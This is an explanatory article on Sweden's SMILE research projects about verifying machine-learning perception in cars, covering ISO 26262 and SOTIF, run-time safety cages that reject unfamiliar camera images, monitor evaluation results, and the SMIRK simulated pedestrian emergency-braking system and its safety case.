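# The SMILE projects on the safety of machine learning in cars, and Markus Borg's part in them

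## The SMILE programme and its first study, 2016 to 2017

SMILE is a series of four Swedish research projects on how to show that a vehicle is safe when its software relies on machine learning. The name is short for "Safety analysis and verification/validation of MachIne LEarning based systems". The research institute RISE has coordinated the series since November 2016, working with vehicle makers and engineering firms. The Swedish innovation agency Vinnova has partly funded it. Markus Borg, a software engineering researcher then at RISE, was lead author of the main SMILE papers.

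The problem concerns perception, the part of a vehicle's software that uses cameras, radar and other sensors to work out what is around the vehicle. Developers increasingly build perception on deep neural networks (DNNs), which are machine-learning models with many layers. A DNN learns its behaviour from training data, whereas a programmer writes the rules in conventional software. An engineer can read those rules line by line and work out what each one does, but a DNN may hold hundreds of millions of numerical weights, which nobody can check one by one against a requirement.

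ISO 26262, the main car safety standard, covers hazards that arise when electrical and electronic systems malfunction. It dates from 2011, before DNNs in vehicles were an issue. Much of it concerns verification and validation (V&V), which means checking that a system meets its requirements and does what its users need. For software, the standard calls for code inspection and for structural coverage, a measure of how much of the code the tests have run. Neither reveals much about a DNN. The code that runs a trained network mostly repeats the same arithmetic, so a single test image can exercise nearly all of it, and even full coverage would not show whether the network recognises a child in the rain.

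A few other terms from safety engineering recur throughout the projects:

- **Automotive safety integrity level (ASIL).** Under ISO 26262, developers rate each hazard by how often the situation arises, how well a driver could control it and how badly people could be hurt. The combination gives a grade from A to D, and D demands the most rigorous development. Functions below A need only normal quality management, which the standard labels QM.
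- **Safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF).** This is the subject of a separate standard, ISO 21448, for hazards that arise though nothing has malfunctioned. A camera system that fails to recognise a person may be running exactly as its developers built it.
- **Operational design domain (ODD).** These are the conditions in which a system is designed to work, such as road type, speed and weather.
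- **Safety case.** This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

In *Explainability First! Cousteauing the Depths of Neural Networks*, a talk on the difficulty of writing a safety case for a DNN, Borg (2019) used the example of a requirement that a car in autonomous highway mode stay at least 50 metres behind the traffic ahead. With conventional software, an engineer can trace that requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. With a DNN, it is unclear where the trace should end. Borg suggested that it could end at a human-readable model of the network, the values of its parameters, or the examples developers used to train and test it, and called the choice an open challenge.

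### Projects, money and people

Vinnova funded SMILE through FFI, a partnership in which the Swedish state and the vehicle industry jointly fund research. Vinnova's records show a grant of SEK 500,000 for the first project, *SMILE Safety analysis and verification/validation of MachIne LEarning based systems*, and several million each for *SMILE II* and *SMILE III*. The largest grant went to the fourth project, which Vinnova lists as *Safety analysis and verification/validation of MachIne LEarning based systems* and the partners call SMILE IV.

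| Project | Dates | Vinnova grant (SEK) | Partners | Main output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMILE I | November 2016 to September 2017 | 500,000 | RISE, QRTECH, Volvo Group, Volvo Cars | Literature review, industry workshops, survey and research agenda |
| SMILE II | October 2017 to September 2019 | 4,694,885 | RISE (Vinnova lists only the coordinator) | Safety cage algorithms and two demonstrators |
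| SMILE III | April 2020 to March 2022 | 6,128,303 | RISE, QRTECH, Semcon, Combitech, Infotiv, ESI Nordics | SMIRK, a simulated emergency braking system, with a safety case for its machine-learning component |
| SMILE IV | September 2023 to November 2026 (planned) | 7,230,000 | RISE, Volvo Group, Dyno Robotics, Infotiv, Halmstad University | Planned: safety methods for small transport and delivery robots |

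The grants add up to about SEK 18.6 million, but the full budgets were larger. RISE lists totals of SEK 12,422,088 for *SMILE III* and SEK 14,460,000 for *SMILE IV*, so Vinnova funded about half of each.

The projects' leadership is only partly documented. SAFER, a Swedish centre for traffic safety research, lists Cristofer Englund as project manager in *SMILE III*. For the other three phases, Vinnova names RISE as coordinator but does not name an individual. Englund, Borg and Duran (2017), all of RISE, wrote the first project's public report, *SMILE*, which lists Englund first among its contacts.

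Borg was first author of the main paper from SMILE I, the SMIRK safety case (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) and the third project's final report, *Public Report SMILE III* (Borg, Bui and colleagues, 2022). In a 2019 talk, Borg described earlier work on safety-critical systems and compiler development at the engineering company ABB, followed by a doctorate at Lund University on machine learning as a tool for software engineers. In *Markus Borg*, a profile for the conference MSR 2024, Borg describes a continuing interest in automotive safety standards and calls SMIRK "our open-source demonstrator". By then Borg had moved to the software company CodeScene and held a part-time post at Lund.

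### What SMILE I asked the industry

SMILE I was a concept study, so its grant was small. Englund and colleagues started with three groups of questions. They asked which methods could guarantee the safe use of trained neural networks in safety-critical vehicle systems. They also asked which vehicle functions need machine learning and what safety requirements apply to those functions. Finally, they asked what the major barriers were and which strategies for overcoming them deserved further work.

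*Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2019), which first appeared as a preprint in December 2018, gives the fullest account of the answers. It narrows the questions to two: the state of the art in V&V for safety-critical machine learning, and the main challenges for DNNs in cars. To keep the work relevant, the team read informally and held workshops with industry. These methods were less rigorous because nobody could repeat them exactly, so the team also used a systematic literature review and a survey for rigour.

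The team held six monthly workshops (five, according to the method section of the 2017 report). One was a joint meeting with ESPLANADE, a project on safety methods for autonomous vehicles, and drew 30 people from 13 partner organisations.

Robustness came up in most of the discussions. Its formal definition is roughly how well a component functions under invalid input or stressful conditions, but in the workshops it usually meant "something you can trust". To get everyone talking about the same thing, the researchers used a simple example, a classifier that reports whether a camera image contains an animal. The classifier is right when it reports an animal that is there or reports nothing when the road is clear. If it misses an animal, the car may hit it. If it reports an animal that is not there, the car may brake hard and be struck from behind.

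Participants wanted both errors to stay rare at dusk, in rain and in sun glare. This is hard because making a classifier more sensitive, so that it misses fewer animals, usually causes more false alarms. A single accuracy figure doesn't show this trade-off. The same errors later became the two hazards in SMIRK's safety case. Borg and colleagues concluded that the field still had to work out how to specify and verify an acceptable level of robustness.

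The animal detector also led the group to discuss training data. The data must match the task and the place of use, including the position, orientation and aperture of the camera and the country where the vehicle drives. Both car and truck makers took part, so one question was whether images from a car's camera could train a system for a truck, whose camera sits much higher. Participants also considered synthetic images. One possible sequence was to train first on simulator data, then on a public collection of street scenes, and finally on data from the region where the vehicle would operate. Participants saw a need to measure how closely such a mixture matched the planned operating environment, but had no agreed way to do so.

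On ISO 26262 the workshops produced mostly open questions:

- Is a DNN a software unit or a component in the standard's terms?
- Can developers treat a misclassification as a hardware failure? The standard sets numerical targets for random hardware failures, whereas it handles software faults as design errors that developers must prevent or remove.
- What would complete test coverage mean for a DNN, and how much would be enough?
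- Which accuracy measures belong in the requirements, and should they then serve as targets for verification?

Borg and colleagues did not believe that quick fixes to ISO 26262 would close the gap, and expected new standards to be necessary. Later events largely support this view, although work on adapting the old standard also continued. In *Outlier Detection as a Safety Measure for Safety Critical Deep Learning*, Henriksson summarises a follow-up study that identified three adaptations critically needed in ISO 26262. The first version of the SOTIF standard came out in 2019. By 2023 a standard on road vehicles and artificial intelligence, ISO PAS 8800, was in preparation, according to *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023). The German research institute Fraunhofer IKS now teaches engineers to apply both in *Machine Learning for safety-critical automotive functions*.

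### From 14 papers to 64

The researchers used snowballing for the systematic review. Starting from a small set of papers, they looked at the works each one cited and the works that cited it. They chose this over a database search because the terminology was still unsettled. A paper qualified if it described the engineering of a machine-learning system, concerned autonomous machines in the physical world, and addressed V&V or safety analysis. It did not have to be about DNNs or cars, because so little literature covered both.

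The start set held 14 papers. In each round, two researchers collected candidates and two others checked them against the criteria. After four rounds the total was 64 by the paper's count. In the printed list, however, four works appear under two numbers each and two different works share the number 58, so there are 61 distinct works going by the reference numbers. The difference is too small to affect the conclusions.

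The review found two clusters of papers, 29 from 2002 to 2007, mostly on neural networks in adaptive flight controllers, and 25 from 2013 to 2016, mostly on cars. Borg and colleagues therefore recommended that the car industry learn from aerospace, which had faced similar certification demands a decade earlier. A NASA-sponsored book from 2006 had already advised engineers to put the training data, network architecture and learning algorithm under configuration management, so that any test result refers to a known version of all three. Such process advice carries over to cars fairly easily, but verification techniques are harder to transfer because the networks in those flight controllers were much simpler than a modern perception DNN.

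The team first tried to sort the challenges and solutions with existing classification schemes. None fitted, so they derived their own from the papers, with seven categories of challenge and five of proposed solution. The most frequent challenge was state-space explosion, which means having too many possible inputs to test. The most frequent proposed solution was formal methods, which aim to prove mathematically that a specification holds.

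However, all 21 challenges in the tally come from eight papers, so their ranking is weak evidence of what researchers in general considered important. A more useful finding is that none of the proposed solutions addressed requirements specification or systems engineering (fitting machine-learning parts together with conventional ones), although the workshop participants had raised both subjects.

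### How practitioners rated the problems and the remedies

The researchers ran an online survey from 1 July to 31 August 2017 to check the review against opinion in industry. Forty-nine practitioners replied, 38 of them based in Europe. Twenty worked mainly in the automotive sector and 14 in aerospace. Sixteen could build machine-learning solutions, alone or with guidance, 25 knew the basic concepts, and eight had no knowledge of machine learning. Nobody claimed to be an expert.

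Twenty-nine respondents agreed that machine learning in safety-critical applications would matter to their organisation, and 29 said their organisation found V&V of such features particularly difficult. Only ten thought their organisation was well prepared.

Respondents then rated how important or promising each category was on a five-step scale: "not at all" (1), "slightly" (2), "somewhat" (3), "moderately" (4) and "extremely" (5). In the preprint, Borg and colleagues give the median and the most common rating for every category. The tables below show these alongside the counts from the literature review.

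| Challenge | What it covers | Count in literature | Median | Most common | No rating, of 49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-space explosion | Very large input space | 6 | 4 | 5 | 12 |
| Robustness | Invalid inputs or stressful conditions | 4 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Requirements specification | Stating what the system should learn to do | 3 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| Test specification | Designing test cases, for example when output varies | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
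| Systems engineering | Combining learned and conventional components | 2 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| Transparency | Black-box nature of the model | 2 | 4 | 5 | 11 |
| Adversarial attacks | Inputs that an attacker designs to mislead the model | 1 | 4 | 4 | 11 |

| Proposed solution | What it covers | Count in literature | Median | Most common | No rating, of 49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal methods | Mathematical proof that a specification holds | 8 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
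| Control theory | Verification based on automatic control and self-adaptive systems | 7 | 4 | 4 | 13 |
| Probabilistic methods | Uncertainty calculation and other statistics | 7 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Simulated test cases | Creating effective test cases | 5 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| Process guidelines | Guidance on data collection, testing and similar work | 4 | 4 | 3 | 8 |

Robustness stands out, with 29 of the 49 respondents calling it extremely important. The other challenges were rated so similarly that the survey gives little basis for ranking them.

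Borg and colleagues contrasted the solutions that academia had concentrated on, namely formal methods, control theory and probabilistic methods, with the simulated test cases that practitioners preferred. The survey results support only a weaker contrast. Eighteen respondents rated simulated test cases extremely promising and 12 moderately so, but the median rating was the same as for formal methods and control theory, and only probabilistic methods had a lower one. The wording also changed between the two parts of the study, from "test case design" in the review, which includes methods that don't use a simulator, to "simulated test cases" in the survey.

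Respondents who knew more about machine learning tended to rate transparency and state-space explosion as more important (rank correlations of 0.61 and 0.54). The researchers suggested that non-experts find these two problems hard to grasp. Many answers about both problems were missing, which is consistent with this explanation because "I don't know" counted as missing.

The larger limit is that the team used a convenience sample, inviting the extended SMILE network and advertising in LinkedIn groups on safety-critical systems. Such a sample can reveal concerns among practitioners, but not how common those concerns are in the industry. People interested in the subject were probably more likely to answer. Some of the invited network had also attended the later workshops, where the team presented results from the review, so the survey was not a fully independent check on the workshops or the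 review. Only 20 respondents were from the automotive industry, too few for firm conclusions about carmakers. The paper announces a discussion of threats to validity near its end but does not include one, although its method section acknowledges that the choice of start set could have skewed the review.

### The research agenda and the choice of the safety cage

Englund and colleagues turned the findings into an agenda with three areas: data, models, and verification and validation. The data area would cover how to collect and manage training examples. The models area would cover ways to combine data from different sources and settings, in particular transfer learning, which adapts what a model has learned on one dataset to another task or place. Verification and validation would cover test cases, test environments, and targets for accuracy and safety that future standards could use.

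For the next project they chose a narrower subject, the safety cage, which is a run-time monitor for rejecting input or output that seems unsafe to rely on. Borg and colleagues later gave three reasons for the choice: the workshop participants had strongly encouraged it; the car industry already used the concept in physical vehicles, so a safety case around it seemed feasible; and the researchers believed that DNN technology was ready to detect unfamiliar input.

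They also cited the survey respondents as motivation, but the survey provides little support for the decision. The team submitted the application for SMILE II on 13 June 2017, more than two weeks before the survey opened, and run-time monitoring was not among the five solutions that respondents rated. The support came from free-text answers, in which one automotive architect wrote that any autonomous driving would have to stay within "guard rails", and an aerospace manager warned, "If the classifier is wrong, then it becomes a hazard". The decision therefore rested on the workshops and on earlier research into safety cages. The programme had not yet tested whether a monitor could recognise the images on which a DNN was likely to fail, and SMILE II took up that question in October 2017.

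## The safety cage developed in SMILE II, 2017 to 2019

SMILE II built safety cages for camera-based perception and tested them in simulators. The cages were meant to handle out-of-distribution (OOD) input, which is input unlike the data used to train a model. A DNN produces an answer for every image. A network trained only on images of sunny motorways will still produce one in thick fog, and that answer can be wrong even when the network's confidence is high.

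### How the cage works

For each camera image, the cage goes through the same steps:

1. A monitor calculates an anomaly score, a number that should be higher the less the image resembles the training data.
2. The cage compares the score with a threshold that the developers have set.
3. If the score is below the threshold, the vehicle uses the DNN's output.
4. If the score is above it, the cage discards the output and triggers a safe action.

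For the safe action, Borg and colleagues envisaged a "safe track", separate software without machine learning. It would keep the vehicle safe with reduced functions, for example by slowing down. Engineers could check this software by conventional methods.

SMILE II tried running the monitor on the image alone and on the DNN's output. Englund and colleagues also planned to collect the rejected images on which the DNN was least certain and use them after the drive to decide what training data to gather next.

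### Where the idea came from

The name "safety cage" comes from *Safe automotive software* (Heckemann, Gesell and colleagues, 2011), which dealt with driver assistance systems whose complex software was hard or impossible to certify under the coming ISO 26262. The paper proposed an architecture with "adaptive software safety cages" that engineers could verify formally. Together with data from several kinds of sensor, the cages would allow lower safety requirements for the control system itself. SMILE took from this work the distinction between a safe region of operation and an invalid region that could lead to danger. In 2016, Adler, Feth and Schneider described a similar component called a "safety supervisor". They also suggested that different systems may need different cages, in which case developers would have to repeat much of the safety work for each new function.

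The other root is a machine learning technique, the classifier with a reject option, which can decline to answer when it cannot give a reliable prediction. Varshney, in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (2016), treats this as a case of "safe fail", like an electrical fuse or the dead man's switch on a train. A person typically then examines the rejected case, but a moving car leaves no time for that, so the SMILE design needed an automatic safe action.

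Varshney also pointed out a weakness in using low confidence as the trigger for rejection, which is the usual method. A classifier's confidence is low near the boundary between two classes, where training examples of both overlap. Far from any training data, the distance to that boundary means little, so confidence can be high even for an input unlike any of the training examples. Varshney therefore advised against using this trigger for rare combinations of features. This advice applies to one of the monitors that SMILE II tested, which relied on the network's own confidence.

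### The argument for splitting the safety requirement

Englund and colleagues chose the cage because they did not think developers could prevent or remove every fault in such a complex system. Their long-term goal was ASIL decomposition, a procedure in ISO 26262 for dividing a safety requirement between redundant parts of a system. Developers could then build the complex function that used the DNN under ordinary quality management (QM), while a much simpler, deterministic cage would have to meet the demanding safety requirement. Engineers would test the cage by traditional methods, or possibly prove it correct.

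With a safety cage, nobody would have to show that the DNN is always right. It would be enough to show that the cage triggers the safe action whenever a wrong answer could cause harm, and that this action is safe. This would take much less work if it works, but it depends on several conditions.

The cage must be independent of the DNN, because a fault that disables both would leave no protection. A monitor that reads the DNN's output is not independent. One that reads only the image is more independent, but it still shares a camera with the DNN, so a dirty lens could affect both.

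The cage must also be simple. Comparing a score with a threshold is simple, but calculating a useful score for a camera image may require another neural network. Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2019) called this a "catch-22" in *Towards Structured Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Supervisors* and asked whether supervising one deep-learning component with another improves safety. In response, they noted that safety engineers often use two independently built components for the same job. Such redundancy can reduce risk, but it does not provide the small, provable cage described in the 2017 argument.

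Finally, the cage must catch important failures, but an unfamiliar input is only a rough sign of failure. A DNN can miss a pedestrian in an image that closely resembles its training data, and an OOD monitor would have no basis for rejecting that image. The DNN can also be right about an unfamiliar image. Henriksson acknowledged in 2023 that traditional OOD detection does not account for whether the model's output will be correct.

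The 2017 plan left the design of the safe action to SMILE III, so SMILE II could at most show whether detection worked. During the project, the researchers also extended the case for the cage beyond ISO 26262. They came to treat driving in surroundings too different from the training data as a SOTIF hazard, and argued that the SOTIF process should itself lead to a requirement for a monitor.

### What moving the threshold does

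If the scores of familiar and unfamiliar images overlap, every threshold causes at least one of the two kinds of error. In a hypothetical example, a monitor scores 1,000 images, 900 showing sunny motorways like those in the training data and 100 showing fog.

| Threshold | Sunny images wrongly rejected | Foggy images wrongly accepted | Images accepted in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (lenient) | 9 of 900 (1%) | 60 of 100 | 951 |
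| 0.5 | 45 of 900 (5%) | 30 of 100 | 885 |
| 0.2 (strict) | 270 of 900 (30%) | 5 of 100 | 635 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.2 cuts the number of accepted foggy images from 60 to 5, but the cage then rejects 270 good images. Each false rejection could make the car slow down unnecessarily, which may be dangerous in traffic.

The balance looks worse when unfamiliar images are rare, as they should be if developers have chosen the training data well. If only one image in 1,000 is unfamiliar and the threshold stays at 0.5, the cage would correctly reject 70 images out of 100,000 and wrongly reject 4,995. At ten images a second, that is about one false alarm every two seconds. A practical cage would therefore have to be far more accurate, or respond only after several suspicious images in a row, which would delay its response.

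The experiments repeatedly use two measures, AUROC and coverage. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes performance over all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen familiar one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect separation. Coverage is the share of all images that the cage accepts. Developers can plot it against risk, the share of accepted images that the DNN gets wrong, to see how much coverage they must give up to reduce risk to a given level.

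### The first evaluation

Jens Henriksson of the engineering firm Semcon led the experiments, working with Borg, Englund and colleagues from Volvo Cars, QRTECH and the University of Gothenburg. Earlier work had mostly tested each monitor with its own data and measure, so the team's first contribution was a common framework with four dataset combinations, six test cases and seven measures. The cases ranged from handwritten digits to real driving videos, with night and rain as the unfamiliar conditions. The 2019 paper reports results for three of the six cases, none of which used real driving images.

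In one of these tests, the monitor used the softmax output of a DNN, a set of probabilities for each class that add up to 1. The anomaly score was 1 minus the highest probability. A best guess of "dog" with a probability of 0.96 gives a score of 0.04, and one with a probability of 0.40 gives a score of 0.60. The DNN was VGG16, a well-known image classifier, which the team trained to 91.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The unfamiliar images came from Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes.

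The other two tests used images from Pro-SiVIC, a driving simulator made by ESI. The familiar images showed a motorway in sunny weather, and the unfamiliar ones showed either city streets or the same motorway scenes with added fog. The monitor in these tests was a variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct images. It also estimates how probable an image is, given what it has learned, and less probable images get higher anomaly scores.

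| Measure | Photographs, softmax monitor | Fog, autoencoder | City, autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.857 | 1 | 1 |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 0.836 | 1 | 1 |
| Unfamiliar images caught when the monitor rejects 5% of familiar ones | 28.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Share of rejections that are correct when the monitor catches 95% of unfamiliar images | 62.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Unfamiliar images accepted when the monitor rejects 95% of familiar ones | 0.22% | 0% | 0% |
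| Coverage at which the DNN regains its original accuracy | 22.6% | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Coverage at which the monitor rejects every unfamiliar image | 0% | 50% | 62% |

The softmax monitor gave little protection, despite an AUROC of 0.857. Half the test images were familiar, so a perfect monitor would have accepted 50% of the images. This one had to accept only 22.6% before the DNN was as accurate as it had been without the unfamiliar images. The DNN gave wrong answers even for some of the images with the lowest anomaly scores. Part of the difficulty was that Tiny ImageNet includes some of the same kinds of animals and vehicles as CIFAR-10.

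The autoencoder separated the simulated scenes perfectly, accepting every familiar image and rejecting all the others. The coverage figures of 50% and 62% are therefore the shares of familiar images in the two tests. However, dense fog and city streets look very different from a sunny motorway. A single simulator produced all the images, and the familiar test set held fewer than 800 of them. The autoencoder was also not supervising a DNN, so the test could not show whether the rejected images would have led to mistakes. The city scores were closer to the motorway scores than the fog scores were, which suggests that smaller changes in the surroundings would have been harder to detect.

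### Small changes in the network, large changes in the monitor

In *Performance analysis of out-of-distribution detection on trained neural networks* (2021), Henriksson, Berger and colleagues next studied whether a monitor works better as the DNN it monitors improves. They trained VGG16, DenseNet-121 and two versions of Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs (passes through the training data), and saved a copy of each network every ten epochs as well as its best version. This let them test the monitors on 21 versions of each network, including some that had begun to overfit, or fit the training images too closely.

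They compared three monitors. The baseline was the softmax score from the first study. ODIN smooths the softmax probabilities and makes a small change to the image that affects familiar images more than unfamiliar ones. OpenMax compares the network's internal response with its responses to the training data and estimates the probability that the image belongs to an unknown class. The unfamiliar images were 10,000 each from Tiny ImageNet, a set of house numbers from Google Street View, and random noise.

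The table gives AUROC in percent for the most accurate version of each network, in the order ODIN / OpenMax / baseline.

| Network | Tiny ImageNet | House numbers | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 87.4 / 84.8 / 86.7 | 97.2 / 93.2 / 95.3 | 95.5 / 95.2 / 99.0 |
| VGG16 | 86.5 / 83.5 / 84.9 | 88.2 / 85.4 / 89.3 | 5.5 / 6.0 / 33.0 |
| Wide ResNet-28 | 89.1 / 87.5 / 87.6 | 83.5 / 84.4 / 88.8 | 99.8 / 95.6 / 97.7 |
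| Wide ResNet-40 | 87.8 / 85.4 / 86.5 | 89.4 / 86.5 / 89.5 | 83.5 / 87.5 / 83.8 |

No monitor was best in every test. ODIN did best on Tiny ImageNet with every network, but the simple baseline did best on house numbers with three of the four. OpenMax was at some disadvantage because its designers intended it for a single threshold, and AUROC covers the full range of thresholds. With VGG16, all three monitors did much worse on random noise than guessing would have, because the noise activated the network more strongly than real photographs did. With Wide ResNet-28, ODIN rejected noise almost perfectly.

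Even the monitors with better scores had to reject between 46% and 72% of the familiar images to catch 95% of the Tiny ImageNet images, depending on the network and the method. This is again partly because the two collections overlap.

Henriksson and colleagues concluded that monitors improve as the network becomes more accurate. The relationship was clear for Tiny ImageNet, weaker for house numbers and absent for noise. More importantly, among versions of a network whose accuracy differed by less than a tenth of a percentage point, AUROC varied by as much as 10 points on Tiny ImageNet and 20 on house numbers. The training results did not show which version would be easier to monitor. Poor tuning of ODIN and OpenMax cannot fully explain the variation, because it also occurred with the baseline, which has no settings to tune.

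This is a serious problem for the 2017 argument. If retraining the DNN can weaken the cage without visibly changing the DNN's accuracy, engineers cannot verify the cage once and then treat the DNN as an ordinary QM component. They would have to test the two together again after every update. The finding applies to monitors that depend on the DNN's internal values or output. An autoencoder that takes only the image as input would avoid this problem.

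### Two demonstrators on a PC

SMILE II also produced two demonstrators, both with camera images as input. One used the VICTA Lab, a facility that simulates a vehicle's electrical architecture, to run an end-to-end driving algorithm, in which a network turns images directly into driving commands. The other showed two safety cage concepts in Pro-SiVIC. According to the project description published by Vinnova, both demonstrators ran on a PC with an Nvidia graphics processor, and moving them to automotive hardware required further work. They therefore provide no evidence that a cage could process images as fast as a camera produces them on a vehicle's own computer.

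This was roughly the stage the partners had aimed for. The 2017 plan was to raise the technology from level 2 to level 4 on the technology readiness scale, where level 4 means validation in a laboratory. The project members reported that Volvo considered the cage a promising approach to an unsolved problem.

### Later tests on driving images

The monitors in the 2021 comparison date from 2016 and 2017, so their scores are a poor guide to how well newer methods would work on the road. The images were also tiny. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, while a 1920 by 1080 frame has about two million. Henriksson warns in his thesis that results on such small images do not transfer directly to realistic camera data.

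Henriksson, Berger, Ursing and Borg took up this problem in 2023 with networks that assign a class, such as road or car, to every pixel. They trained three networks on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, and tested them on four driving datasets. Their monitor measured how far the network's response to a pixel lay from its typical response for the predicted class, allowing for the normal spread within that class. According to Henriksson's summary of the results, rejecting pixels with large distances greatly reduced the risk of misclassification, even on datasets not used in training. Rejection again reduced coverage, because the vehicle had no usable label for the rejected parts of the image.

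Another paper from 2023, also led by Henriksson, proposed wider uses for OOD detection. Developers could use the frequency of unfamiliar images to help decide whether software is ready for release, or to find conditions to add to the training data before extending the operational design domain. On the road, a sequence of unfamiliar images, rather than a single one, would be a reason for the vehicle to move to a state of minimal risk.

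## How SMILE III built SMIRK and argued that it is safe, 2020 to 2022

SMILE III began in April 2020 and built a safety cage into a complete driver-assistance system. According to SAFER, the project also aimed to design an architecture for connecting cages to perception software and to better understand how future safety standards would affect the development of such systems.

The team built its own system because it knew of no open one with a safety case that researchers could study. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) explains that SOTIF sets out what a safety case must cover but leaves each developer to work out how to collect the evidence and argue that it is sufficient. The team wanted to work through those details in public, so it built SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system whose code, training data and safety case are freely available. *SMIRK* (Socha,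 Borg and Henriksson, 2022) presents the system as a platform for research on testing, requirements and V&V.

SMIRK runs only in Pro-SiVIC, the simulator used in SMILE II, and its developers forbid its use in real vehicles. The safety case covers only the machine-learning component. In the public code repository, RISE's *SMIRK*, the developers assume that the rest of the development meets ISO 26262 and offer no safety argument for the third-party tools.

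### The operational design domain

The team chose ideal conditions so that it could finish a complete safety case. SMIRK's ODD is a single-lane asphalt road through open green fields, with clear lane markings and a gravel shoulder, on a clear day with the sun overhead. The car has clean sensors and drives at up to 70 km/h with no other traffic. At most one pedestrian is present, standing still or moving in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h.

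SMIRK only brakes, and the first version always brakes at full force. The driver does everything else and remains responsible for the car. Even for a system this limited, the paper containing the safety case is 69 journal pages long.

### One braking decision

Suppose the car is travelling at 16 m/s (58 km/h) and a pedestrian is standing on the road 60 m ahead. SMIRK goes through these steps:

1. The radar detects an object, and SMIRK divides the distance by the closing speed to get the time to collision. Here it is 60 ÷ 16 = 3.75 seconds. This is below the limit of 4 seconds, so SMIRK continues. At 70 m the result would have been 4.4 seconds, and SMIRK would have waited.
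2. A DNN called the pedestrian detector looks for a person in the latest camera image. If it finds none, SMIRK does not brake.
3. The uncertainty manager, the main part of the safety cage, passes the image to an autoencoder, which checks whether the detected object resembles the training data.
4. A rule engine checks whether the detection is plausible. One of its rules is that pedestrians do not fly.
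5. If the combined confidence is high enough, SMIRK applies the brakes.

The architecture and the 4-second limit come from PeVi, a pedestrian detection system described in earlier research. Borg and colleagues checked the limit against braking distances at different speeds. As a rough illustration, a car that slows by 8 m/s every second needs 16 m to stop from 16 m/s. It can easily stop for a pedestrian 60 m away, but not for one who steps out 15 m ahead.

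The pedestrian detector is YOLOv5s, a small version of a widely used open-source model. YOLO stands for "You Only Look Once", because a single network both locates and classifies objects. The network divides the image into a grid and predicts, for each cell, rectangles called bounding boxes that may contain an object. Each box has a confidence score, and the model removes boxes that duplicate one another. YOLOv5s has 191 layers and about 7.5 million parameters.

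The team trained the model from scratch to recognise only pedestrians. SMIRK accepts a detection if its confidence is at least 0.448. The team chose this threshold to limit false detections to 0.1% of images in the part of the development data reserved for tuning.

### How the autoencoder recognises unfamiliar objects

SMIRK's autoencoder compresses an image to 1,024 numbers, about a thirtieth of its original size, and then reconstructs the image from them. Because it learned to do this on the training images, it should reconstruct similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. The anomaly score is the mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between the original and reconstructed pixel values.

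Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, and three pixels with values of 0.20, 0.50 and 0.80 come back as 0.25, 0.45 and 0.90. The squared differences are 0.0025, 0.0025 and 0.01, so the mean is 0.005. This is above SMIRK's threshold of 0.004, so SMIRK would reject the image. The team set the threshold so that the number of rejected images roughly matched the number of unfamiliar ones in the tuning data.

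At first the team gave the autoencoder the whole camera image. This showed promise for detecting large changes such as nightfall or heavy fog, but a small object on the road hardly affected the score. The team then tried three ways of cropping the image around the detected object. Stretching the contents of the bounding box to the average proportions of a pedestrian worked best. The final cage therefore mainly checks the object and is less suited to detecting that the car has left its ODD.

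Two further rules determine when the cage acts:

- **It checks only objects at least 10 m away.** At close range the autoencoder could not reliably tell cylinders from pedestrians, probably because few training images showed pedestrians so near. A longer minimum distance would have made the check more accurate, but SMIRK could then have used it less often.
- **"Once an anomaly, always an anomaly."** After the cage has rejected an object, SMIRK ignores it in all later images. The ODD allows only one object at a time, so SMIRK does not have to work out which object it rejected.

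The second rule prevents SMIRK from braking for a traffic cone that looks like a person in one image out of twenty. But if the cage wrongly rejects a pedestrian before braking starts, SMIRK will not brake for that person, even if every later image is clear.

### From two hazards to numerical targets

SMIRK's main safety requirement is to brake if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. At a workshop on hazards and risks, the project partners identified two hazards. SMIRK could miss a pedestrian and fail to brake, or it could brake when it should not, which is called ghost braking.

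The partners rated a missed pedestrian as the more severe hazard, with a high risk of death, though the driver can still brake. Ghost braking can also be fatal, and the driver has almost no chance to counteract it. The paper does not assign an ASIL to either hazard.

The team then addressed each hazard with a requirement on the machine-learning component. To avoid missed pedestrians, the component must identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios once the time to collision falls below 4 seconds. To avoid ghost braking, it must reject false detections that do not resemble the training data. This requirement covers only part of the hazard, because the detector could also mistake an object that resembles the training data for a person.

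Six numerical targets make the requirements testable:

| Property | Target | Distance to pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93% of pedestrians identified | Up to 80 m |
| Missed detections | At most 7% | Up to 50 m |
| False detections per image | At most 0.1% | Up to 80 m |
| Misses in a sequence of five images | No more than one, in 99% of sequences | Up to 80 m |
| Position error | At most 50 cm | Up to 80 m |
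| Speed | At least 10 images per second | Not applicable |

For SMIRK, a detection counts as correct if the predicted and true bounding boxes have an intersection over union of at least 0.5. This is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A box that covers only part of a real pedestrian can therefore count as a false detection, even though braking would be the right response.

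The target for sequences is stricter than it looks. If a detector missed 7% of pedestrians and the misses were independent, about 4% of five-image sequences would contain more than one miss. To stay within the permitted 1% of sequences, the detector could miss only about 3% of pedestrians.

The 80 m limit also leaves a small gap. If the car drives at 70 km/h and a pedestrian runs towards it at nearly 15 km/h, the time to collision falls below 4 seconds at about 94 m. The accuracy target applies only from 80 m, about 0.6 seconds later.

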